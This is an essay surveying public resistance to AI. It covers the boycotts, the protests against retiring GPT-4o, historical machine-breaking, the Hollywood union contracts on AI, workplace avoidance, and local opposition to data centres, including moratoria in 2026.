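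OpenAI's own employees were another source of pressure. Altman planned an all-staff meeting on 3 March to discuss what to do next. On 1 October, Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, described a New York Times report that Brockman would not complete his donations to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. He and his wife had promised it $50 million. Brockman's decision met part of QuitGPT's original demand, but Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, credits OpenAI's staff and cites internal messages. Months of bad publicity may have made employees more willing to object, but the boycott had peaked seven months earlier.

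QuitGPT's website recommended Claude, Gemini and smaller services that were open source or that it considered more private, rather than asking people to give up AI. This made switching easy, but it also made the boycott a weak way to oppose military AI, because Anthropic had supplied the Pentagon before the dispute and objected only to particular uses. By June, TechSpot was citing reports that the National Security Agency used one of Anthropic's models for offensive cyber operations. Subscribers who moved to Claude took a side in the argument over limits, but they were still paying a company whose models the government used.

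The historian Rutger Bregman, who promoted QuitGPT, saw its narrow focus as a strength. Alberto quotes him comparing it with the boycotts of Nestlé in 1977 and Bud Light in 2023, which had a clear target and gave people good alternatives. In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a much broader boycott. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argues that the leading developers are doing something irreversible and dangerous "without public consent", and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for the risks. People who join his boycott refuse the technology itself and cannot switch to a competitor, so they have to give up much more.

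### Features that lasted a day or a week

Meta withdrew an unpopular AI feature in July 2026 without facing a large boycott. The company had just launched an image model called Muse Image. The feature let Instagram users ask Meta's chatbot for pictures inspired by other people's public accounts, and the chatbot could use the photographs on those accounts as references. Lacsina, in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*, reports that users questioned whether they had agreed to this. Meta replied that they could control the use of their public content in their privacy settings, but privacy advocates said that most people did not understand those settings.

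Meta removed the feature less than a week after launching it. The company said it had paused the rollout in response to feedback and wanted more time to refine the feature, but did not say when or whether it would return. A pause leaves Meta free to bring the feature back with a different default.

Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth even faster, after one day, according to *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026). Stan presents both withdrawals as part of a wider backlash against companies that had spent two years adding generative AI across their products. Lacsina points out that companies increasingly release AI products early and change them after seeing how people react. On that view, the public is testing these products unpaid, and a withdrawal is more a normal part of that testing than a defeat.

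Refusing to use Meta's tool would not have protected the people who objected, because strangers could still use their photographs in it. They could have made their accounts private or left Instagram, but they would have lost much of what they used Instagram for. Complaining in public required them to give up less, and it succeeded because it put the company's reputation at risk.

Meta probably found it easier to withdraw the feature because it had so little to lose. The feature was only days old, so few people could have come to depend on it, no outside customer had a contract for it, and Meta kept the underlying image model. OpenAI, by contrast, would have had to break an agreement with the US government. The Google and Meta cases cannot show how often complaints succeed, however, because an unpopular feature that stays in place rarely makes the news.

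### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option. These users objected to a replacement they had not asked for rather than to AI itself, so their protest helps test whether a backlash against an AI product is about AI or about changes a company imposes.

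*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person had named the chatbot Rui and felt it was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Another, who ran a creative business, said losing the model without notice was a huge blow. Users also objected to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

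Lai then used lists of words and phrases to test whether people who felt they had lost a choice protested differently. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share rose to 51.6% among posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", though there were only 31 of these. Grief and betrayal were not clearly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai concludes that the removal of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest about rights.

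The results only weakly support that conclusion. Lai treats them as associations and notes that the posts came from just 381 accounts. The two things being compared are also close in meaning. The rights category included language about choice and consent, which someone complaining that OpenAI had forced a change on them was likely to use whatever their reason for protesting.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts and had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sort them using categories that Wu had written. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could have up to two reasons:

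| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

These are shares of posts, and the average account posted almost ten times, so a few very active people could have a large effect on the results. People who liked GPT-5, or who quietly moved to another chatbot, had little reason to use the hashtag.

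Both studies suggest that imposed change can provoke a backlash among people who like AI, but not that imposition was the whole problem. More posts in Wu's study mentioned trust or the model's style than mentioned rights, and many of those users would probably have missed GPT-4o no matter how OpenAI had removed it. Only 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch. Lai's explanation, based on Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice, is that people who believed their companion existed only inside ChatGPT could not take it to a competitor, so they had to persuade OpenAI to keep it.

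These kinds of backlash differ in what would satisfy the people involved. Keeping GPT-4o available would have satisfied most #Keep4o users, and asking permission before using people's photographs would have answered the main complaint about Meta's tool. The critics who wanted AI controls in Firefox were also asking for a choice. QuitGPT's supporters could already stop using ChatGPT, but they wanted OpenAI to change its conduct, so no setting in the product could have satisfied them. Marcus wants people to stop using generative AI altogether, so more options would not satisfy him either.

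In 2026, OpenAI gave users two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced the decision on 29 January and removed the model on 13 February. The notice gave people time to prepare but no way to keep the model. Posting under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, well above its level during the successful protest of August 2025. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, so the August protest delayed the model's removal by about six months.

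## Refusal by workers

Workers can sometimes stop an AI deployment that lost subscription revenue would barely affect, because they can withhold labour the company needs to build the system, run it or supply it with material. However, their employer can replace them, possibly with the system they objected to.

### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who smashed machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties they broke stocking frames, on which knitters had made hosiery for two centuries. The knitters wanted better pay and an end to the cheap stockings, cut from wide pieces of fabric, that they thought were ruining the trade. In Yorkshire, the men who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked shearing frames that did the same job, and in Lancashire crowds attacked mills with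 power looms.

The British government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, far more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's armies in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January.

Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, argues that the Midlands knitters broke frames to force concessions from their employers, and he rejects the view that they were blindly revolting against progress. They attacked old frames as well as new ones. He calls the method "collective bargaining by riot" and shows that it had often worked in the eighteenth century. Northumberland miners who burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s won a sizeable wage rise, and violent disputes among West Country weavers in 1726 and 1727 ended in something like a collective contract.

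Whether knitters needed to break frames to put pressure on a firm depended on who owned the frames. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham reported a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray, whose knitters mostly owned their frames and could hurt the firm by stopping work. Most other firms rented frames to their knitters, which gave the firms much more control, and the clerk thought destroying the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce these firms. It also kept strike-breakers from using the frames. The knitters worked in scattered cottages and had no strike fund, so an ordinary strike would have been hard to sustain.

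Some machine breakers did object to the machines themselves, though selectively. In Lancashire between 1778 and 1780, they spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed larger ones, which were suitable only for factories. Hobsbawm thinks resistance to new machines was surprisingly weak overall, partly because employers usually installed them when trade was good and other work was easy to find. By the time trade declined, employers had recruited new workers to run the machines and no longer needed the original workers. The shearmen, who finished woollen cloth, resisted for longer because they were highly skilled and well organised, and they kept much of their control over the labour market even after some of the work had been mechanised.

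The shearmen's main achievement was to delay the spread of finishing machines. Riots in Wiltshire in 1802 postponed it, and petitioners in 1816 recalled that Trowbridge had no such machines during the war with France but was by then getting more every day. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can tell how much of such delays was due to the workers and how much to employers who also disliked the machines. Many small masters thought the machines gave their larger rivals an advantage.

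### The Swing riots

In August 1830, farm labourers in Kent began to riot against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties, in the name of a fictitious Captain Swing, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Army units put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

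In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines across 9,674 parishes, and court records and newspapers to locate the riots. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison could be misleading. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for a cause of machine use unrelated to the labourers' mood, and chose soil. Early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none of it. The two kinds of parish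 had been equally peaceful before 1830, but those on heavy soil had fewer riots once the Swing disturbances began. On this evidence, each extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

This number is surprisingly large, given that the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Part of the explanation may be that the estimate is per recorded machine, and most machines were not recorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had appeared in advertisements mentioning the machines. If about one machine in nine was recorded everywhere, each actual machine would account for roughly 0.7 riots, which is still a large effect.

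In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. They interpret it, in Hirschman's terms, to mean that labourers near the towns could leave ("exit") instead of rioting, while those farther away could only protest ("voice").

Farm labourers had very little bargaining power, but they may have had more lasting success than the Luddites. Hobsbawm writes that the labourers soon lost their wage rises, but the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". In a 2017 version of their study, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. Their 2020 article focuses on the causes of the riots and does not repeat this finding in its conclusions.

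Even if adoption did slow, fear of the labourers may not have been the only reason. Some farmers in Wiltshire had put their machines out in the open for rioters to destroy. Magistrates in several places advised farmers to stop using the machines, until Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. Farmers who had never been keen on the machines may have welcomed a reason not to replace them.

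### Who bears the losses

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that resistance of this kind protects some people's livelihoods at the cost of general prosperity. A new technology often hurts a small group badly and at once, while its benefits reach many more people a little at a time, including people not yet born. The losers therefore have much more reason to organise. If they can regularly use politics or violence to keep new methods out, the whole economy may stagnate. Mokyr thinks that Britain industrialised first partly because its government took the innovators' side. (Juma's argument about GM crops is similar.)

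This progress still harmed many workers at the time. Threshing machines produced the same grain with less labour, and Caprettini and Voth note that landowners' profits rose while labour's share of income fell. Horses, women and boys working the machines replaced men with flails. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. In the textile trades, according to a commentary in Project Syndicate (2014), home weavers had to keep paying for the hire and upkeep of their equipment while the price of their cloth fell, which pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty. Nobody compensated the weavers, though their great-grandchildren were much better off.

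Mokyr's argument is strongest against resistance that permanently blocks a useful technology. It is weaker against workers who want a share of the gains or time to adjust, because an employer can meet those demands and still use the technology. Hollywood's unions mostly won concessions of this kind from the studios.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, began a 148-day strike on 2 May 2023. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, joined in July and struck for 118 days. Pay was a central issue in both strikes, and AI became one of the most prominent. National Law Review's *Automating Entertainment* (2023) reports that the writers asked for a rule that only people could produce "literary material", such as screenplays and outlines, and for a ban on AI-generated source material. The studios rejected the proposal and offered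 annual meetings about the technology instead.

Five months without writers persuaded them to agree to much more. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the terms in the 2023 contract:

- AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces can count as literary material.
- If a company gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script, the company must treat the writer as the script's first writer and cannot pay only a rewrite fee.
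- A writer may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it.
- The company must tell the writer if any material it provides is AI-generated or includes AI-generated material.
- The guild reserves the right to argue that using writers' work to train AI is prohibited.

The contract still allows studios to generate scripts with AI, but it removes much of the financial reason to do so, because a studio that wants a person to fix the script must pay that person as if the AI draft did not exist.

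The actors' 2023 contract dealt mainly with digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's voice or likeness. Studios generally needed the performer's consent, but they could alter a performance without asking again if the result stayed within what had been "scripted, performed and/or recorded". They could also use a replica to dub an actor into another language. A studio that wanted to use a synthetic performer, generated by AI and not recognisable as any real actor, had to notify the union and bargain over it.

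### What changed in 2026

Both unions agreed to new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. The writers kept all of their 2023 protections, according to the WGA summary. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists the main additions and changes for actors.

| Issue | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing scripts to train commercial AI | Writers' guild reserved the right to object | Studio must notify the guild in writing and discuss the licence if asked |
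| Dubbing an actor with a digital replica | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Using a replica that the studio did not create | Consent needed, pay open to negotiation | At least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where a human performance would earn them |
| Synthetic performers in human roles | Studio must notify the union and bargain | Studio must also show "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages above a human actor's pay |

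The actors also won a rule that, in future strikes, bars producers from using a performer's replica if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. The rule protects the actors' power to stop production, because studios with enough replicas could otherwise keep filming without them. The Midlands knitters had broken frames partly to protect the same power.

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that observers had expected the actors to propose a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production that used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what it would have paid a human. Studio sources said the idea was a nonstarter because studios had not yet used synthetic performers. The contract does not include the tax and relies instead on "significant additional value", which it does not define.

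Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the actors' chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty itself will deter studios from using synthetic performers. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which could disrupt a filming schedule, and a studio that lost might owe more than an actor's fee. This may deter studios until the first arbitration, but a ruling that accepted a weak justification would make synthetic performers much less risky to use.

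The terms on training are weaker still. Writers can ask to discuss pay when a studio licenses their scripts, but the studio does not have to agree to pay them. According to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*, the studios did not want to set compensation for such licences in this round of talks. The writers also had other priorities, because the industry was shrinking and had fewer jobs, healthcare costs were rising quickly, and the guild was concentrating on rescuing its health fund. A strike is also less of a threat to studios that are already making fewer programmes.

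Members of both unions still approved the contracts easily. The WGA (2026) announced that the writers voted 90.38% in favour. WAND reports that more than 90% of the actors who voted were also in favour, on a turnout of about 19%.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's engineers won a concession in 2018 without a union contract or a strike. In 2017 the US Defense Department had started Project Maven to identify people and objects in drone footage with machine learning, and Google supplied some of the technology. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen people resigned.

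In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Its engineers had some of the shearmen's advantages. Machine-learning experts were scarce, and those who left could easily find work with a competitor. Google could also give way without losing much business, since Maven was a tiny part of its work, although managers had hoped it would lead to larger military contracts.

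After Google withdrew from Maven, the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025, Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. In its revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it no longer rules out weapons or surveillance by name.

A studio that wants to drop a protection has to bargain with the union, but Google could rewrite its principles whenever it liked. In 2026, objections from OpenAI's staff helped persuade Brockman to stop funding a super PAC, and he too could reverse his decision without bargaining. Employees who win a change of policy must stay organised to keep it, but many of those who signed a letter will eventually leave.

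### Avoiding AI at work

Most people who avoid AI at work do so without a letter or a strike. *Most of you are rejecting AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. In the previous 30 days, 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work manually, and another 33% had not used AI at all. WalkMe, owned by SAP, sells products that help employers get staff to use company software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that employers have this problem.

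The 54% probably includes many people who were not refusing AI. A worker who once gave up on a slow tool would count the same as one who objected to it on principle. WalkMe also found that workers lose the equivalent of 51 working days a year to "technology friction", which suggests that frustration explains much of the avoidance.

Gallup's figures for American employees also don't separate refusal from other reasons for not using AI. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, which covers the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. The other 47% used it less often or never, but some of them may have had no access to it or no task it could help with.

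A survey of visual artists offers better evidence of deliberate refusal. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 92% strongly disliked it. These figures are weak evidence about artists in general, because the researchers recruited through a convention, personal contacts and social media, and people with strong objections had more reason to respond. The survey is more useful as evidence of how artists refuse.

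Freelancers often found that their refusal to use AI suited their clients. Some publishers discouraged AI because of concerns about copyright or their reputation, and one illustrator said that art directors would blacklist anyone caught using it. Another artist had attracted clients partly by working without AI. These artists could refuse AI and keep earning because there was demand for work made without it.

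Artists in formal employment were more likely to face pressure to use AI. One recalled a boss saying that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", even though every department that tried it had reported that it did some things much worse. Others avoided the subject with their managers or refused to update Photoshop, which kept adding AI features. Some who never generated images still had to work from AI images that clients sent. Many had little bargaining power: 57% said AI had reduced their individual negotiating power, and only 12% belonged to a union, although 38% worked in an industry that had one.

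### Why quiet avoidance rarely wins a change

An employer can't negotiate over an objection it hasn't heard. Usage records may show that an illustrator never opens an image generator, but not why. She may object to how the developer obtained its training images, or she may work faster by hand. In either case, her manager may respond with more training or stricter instructions to use the tool.

Speaking up alone is risky because an employer can easily discipline or replace one person. American labour law generally protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union, but it gives much less protection to someone who silently ignores an instruction. Workers who avoid an AI tool may also not know how many colleagues are doing the same, so a majority could object without knowing they are a majority.

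Quiet avoidance can still end a deployment, because a company may cancel its licence for an expensive tool if it sees that few people use it. But the company makes that decision alone, usually to save money, and can buy another tool the following year. The workers get no say in the replacement and no right to decline it.

The writers' contract provides that right, and the guild helps its members use it. It asks writers to report when an employer gives them AI-generated material or asks them to use AI, so that it learns of problems they might otherwise keep to themselves. It also tells them to refuse if a company wants to use AI to transcribe a pitch meeting, because it considers the transcript free written work. Since this is the union's advice to its members, a company that meets one refusal can expect the same answer from the next writer.

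## Local opposition to data centres and surveillance systems

A town council can refuse a data centre on behalf of its residents because it controls what people may build in the town, much as a union can refuse AI on its members' behalf because it has a contract with their employer. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of computer servers. The largest, known as hyperscale data centres, hold thousands of servers and need huge amounts of electricity and a steady supply of water for cooling, according to ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Even if people near a proposed site have never paid for a chatbot, the developer may need permission from the council they elect.

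### Powers over land, electricity and contracts

Zoning is the main power that American communities have over data centres. A local government divides its land into districts and lists what people may build in each. If a district's list includes data centres, a developer can build one "by right", which means officials must approve any plan that meets the published standards. Otherwise the developer has to ask the council to rezone the land or grant a special permit. Officials then hold a public hearing and can refuse the request or set conditions on noise, height or distance from homes. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Prince William County in Virginia moved in September 2026 to end by-right development so that its officials could decide on each project.

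A data centre needs building and environmental permits and a very large electricity connection. State commissions regulate most private electricity companies and often have to approve the power lines or special contracts that a data centre requires. Residents can object at a commission's hearings, but commissioners answer to the whole state rather than one town. When a city is the customer, as with police cameras, its council can vote against the contract. Councils and states can also impose a moratorium, which usually gives officials time to write new rules.

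A council that refuses to rezone a field stops a data centre from being built there, whatever the developer is willing to pay. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription only takes $20 a month from a company that can look for another subscriber. The council's refusal also overrules any residents who wanted the jobs or tax revenue. In Hirschman's terms, the residents who object are using voice backed by law, and the developer can exit by taking the project to another county.

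State law sets the powers of local governments, and courts can overturn their decisions. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI firms have begun suing over refusals, already with some success. Residents may also find out about a project late, because developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Some states now restrict these agreements, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

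### Saline Township, Michigan

In 2025 the developer Related Digital proposed a data centre on farmland in Saline Township, a rural community near Ann Arbor. OpenAI and Oracle planned to use the centre, which would draw 1.4 gigawatts, more than many cities use. The land was zoned only for farming and related uses, so the developer needed the township to rezone it. In September, after residents had crowded into its meetings, the township board voted 4–1 against the change.

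Related Digital and the landowners sued within days. Michigan law bars a community from using zoning to exclude a lawful land use entirely if there is a demonstrated need for it, and the developer argued that the township had done so. The township, which has a few thousand residents, would have had to pay for a long case against a well-funded company and could have lost. In October the board settled, allowing the project to go ahead. In return, the developer accepted limits on noise and water use and promised about $14 million for local fire services, farmland preservation and community projects.

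Opponents then turned to the electricity supply. The utility, DTE, asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve its contracts for the site without a full hearing, where other parties could question witnesses. The commission approved them in December, with conditions meant to keep other customers from paying the data centre's costs. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction had begun despite the vote, and put the project's cost at $16 billion.

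The township's refusal therefore led to restrictions that a court can enforce, though most people at the meetings had wanted no data centre at all. Opponents did better in Wake County, North Carolina, where a developer withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data centre after zoning changes and protests (Fortune, June 2026), although the developer can still apply somewhere else.

### Blocked, delayed or cancelled

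Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published in May 2026, reports that 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Gallup has asked about nuclear plants since 2001, and opposition has never passed 63%.

Gallup's question was hypothetical for most people. Fortune (2026) cites an advisory firm's finding that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. That does not make their opposition less sincere, but telling Gallup about it takes much less effort than spending an evening at a zoning hearing.

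Data Center Watch, a research initiative of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the best-known count of disputed projects. It also sells detailed reports on the political risks of building data centres, so it benefits when developers and investors take those risks seriously. Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The number of groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, in 49 states.

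TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports lower figures for the second quarter. Data Center Watch found 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth $68 billion, and 843 opposition groups, still in every state except Hawaii. The value of the disrupted projects had almost halved, while the number of groups had barely changed. Public interest persisted, with more than 500,000 people signing a petition against one project in Tennessee that quarter.

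Data Center Watch's totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. Other organisations count cancellations separately. Heatmap, a news company that covers energy and climate, found two cancellations due to local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) then reported a record for the first quarter, which Fortune puts at more than 20. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026), citing the climate company Relae, reports 16 cancellations due to community opposition in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion.

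| Period | Source of the count | What it includes | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 25 |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 |
| January to March 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | more than 20 |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 |

If Heatmap and Data Center Watch were looking at mostly the same disputes, developers cancelled a little over a quarter of the projects disrupted in early 2026. This estimate is rough because each organisation uses its own criteria for what counts as a project and when opposition caused it to fail. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the energy research firm Sightline Climate had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February and said most projects faced delays instead.

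Data centres are also delayed for reasons other than local opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected delays to between 30% and 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026, because of limited power and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the widely repeated claim that half of the year's projects were in trouble, though it accepts that some have been delayed or cancelled. A developer who cannot get electricity has little reason to keep fighting for a permit, so a lack of power may have contributed to some cancellations that trackers attribute to opposition.

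### Moratoria in force in late 2026

Maine almost became the first state to pause data centres. Its legislature voted in April to stop issuing permits for those drawing 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project in the town of Jay that had strong local support, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. A statewide moratorium takes the decision away from all towns, including those that want a data centre.

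New York went further in June, when its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on permits (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul instead imposed a moratorium by executive order. It covers new hyperscale projects that need more than 50 megawatts, and lasts for up to a year while officials study the effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. Large electricity users in the state, including data centres, were seeking more than 12 gigawatts of connections, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Some legislators want permanent rules. At the start of December, a bill to regulate data centres more strictly was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

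Aton (2026) reported in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Urbano counted eight new local moratoria in one week in September. The table lists New York's moratorium and some of the local ones, with their scheduled end dates, which officials could change.

| Place | Measure | Adopted | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Moratorium, projects over 50 megawatts | 14 July 2026 | By July 2027 |
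| Superior, Wisconsin | One-year moratorium | 16 June 2026 | June 2027 |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 18-month moratorium | 30 June 2026 | December 2027 |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Six-month moratorium | 3 August 2026 | February 2027 |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Moratorium, citing water supply | 10 August 2026 | End of 2031 |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Permanent ban | September 2026 | None |

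Several of these places acted when they had no project to refuse. Harpersville did so after developers approached its neighbours, and Independence County had no specific proposal. A council that acts early avoids the position of Saline Township, which had to defend its decision against a developer who had already spent money on a site. Superior acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre just across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Its moratorium can keep a similar project out of Superior but has no effect on Hermantown.

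The pressure extends to Republican-led states such as Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit. Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures on data centres that advanced during the 2026 election cycle, some of which would require voter approval for new projects.

### A binding constraint?

Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley wrote in a note on the midterm elections that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", particularly on data centre construction, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. In economics, calling the pushback a binding constraint means that companies would build more without it.

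Data centre construction has kept rising. The property firm CBRE found record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4% of the space in the main American markets vacant (Vincent, 2026). In the autumn, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described the delays and moratoria as real but "not the whole story". Fortune puts the largest American technology companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at a record $725 billion, most of it for data centres.

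The disrupted projects are also a small share of what developers have planned. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The 120 projects that Data Center Watch recorded as blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026 equal about 4% of that number and 7% of the total value. They averaged $1.65 billion each, compared with less than $1 billion for all planned projects, so opponents seem to be challenging larger projects, or else trackers are more likely to notice them.

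Morgan Stanley could still be right despite record construction. Developers got permission for the buildings now going up some time ago, so refusals in 2026 would mostly reduce construction in later years. The low vacancy rate also shows that companies want more space than they can get, but shortages of power and equipment could explain that even without local opposition. The evidence for Morgan Stanley's view would be stronger if developers who had already secured electricity could not find sites.

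If electricity or equipment limits how many data centres companies can build, a local refusal changes where one goes without reducing the total. There are signs that construction is moving. CBRE found that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia, long the industry's centre, in space under construction. Residents of Prince William County, in Northern Virginia, have fought data centres for years, but developers also choose sites for their land prices and available power. CBRE now lists local approval alongside power and fibre connections as a factor in choosing sites. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* reports that investors have noticed the opposition and are still putting money in, so they seem to expect the industry to find ways to keep building.

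### Power bills, water and noise

Refusing a data centre limits computing capacity in general. The same servers can run a chatbot, a hospital's records or a weapons contractor's software, and a company that loses one site decides for itself which services to run on the capacity it has left. It will probably protect the most profitable ones. A parent who dislikes chatbots in schools can therefore help to defeat a data centre without removing a single chatbot from a classroom. (Proposals to ban superintelligence at least name the technology they are meant to stop.)

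Many opponents object to data centres' effects on resources and local life rather than to AI itself. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned heavy use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned traffic, crowding or other effects on local life, and a similar share mentioned higher bills or other costs. Most of the remaining reasons were concerns about AI itself.

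Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* argues that a main anxiety behind the opposition to data centres is that AI will take people's jobs. It considers complaints about water often overstated, but takes those about electricity bills, tax breaks and constant low-frequency noise seriously. Gallup's results don't rule out the argument about jobs. Zoning law may also affect the reasons people give in public. A council can defend a refusal in court if it rests on noise or traffic, but not if it rests on dislike of what the computers will do, so an opponent who cares mainly about AI has good reason to talk about noise at the hearing.

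Whether a company's concessions satisfy opponents depends on why they object. A developer can pay for grid improvements, build farther from homes, or use a cooling system that recirculates its water, and technology companies have begun offering to cover increases in electricity costs. Each of these measures might satisfy some of the people Gallup surveyed, but none would satisfy someone who thinks the company should not be building more powerful AI.

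The opposition also has drawbacks for people who want the project. Among those in favour of a local data centre, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% tax revenue. Most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens, but the tax revenue can pay for schools and roads for years unless the local government has waived it to attract the developer.

### City bans on police facial recognition

Objections to police cameras are much more likely than objections to data centres to be about what the technology does. Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. Police forces buy it, so the people it identifies can't opt out by closing an account, but they may vote for the council that controls the police budget.

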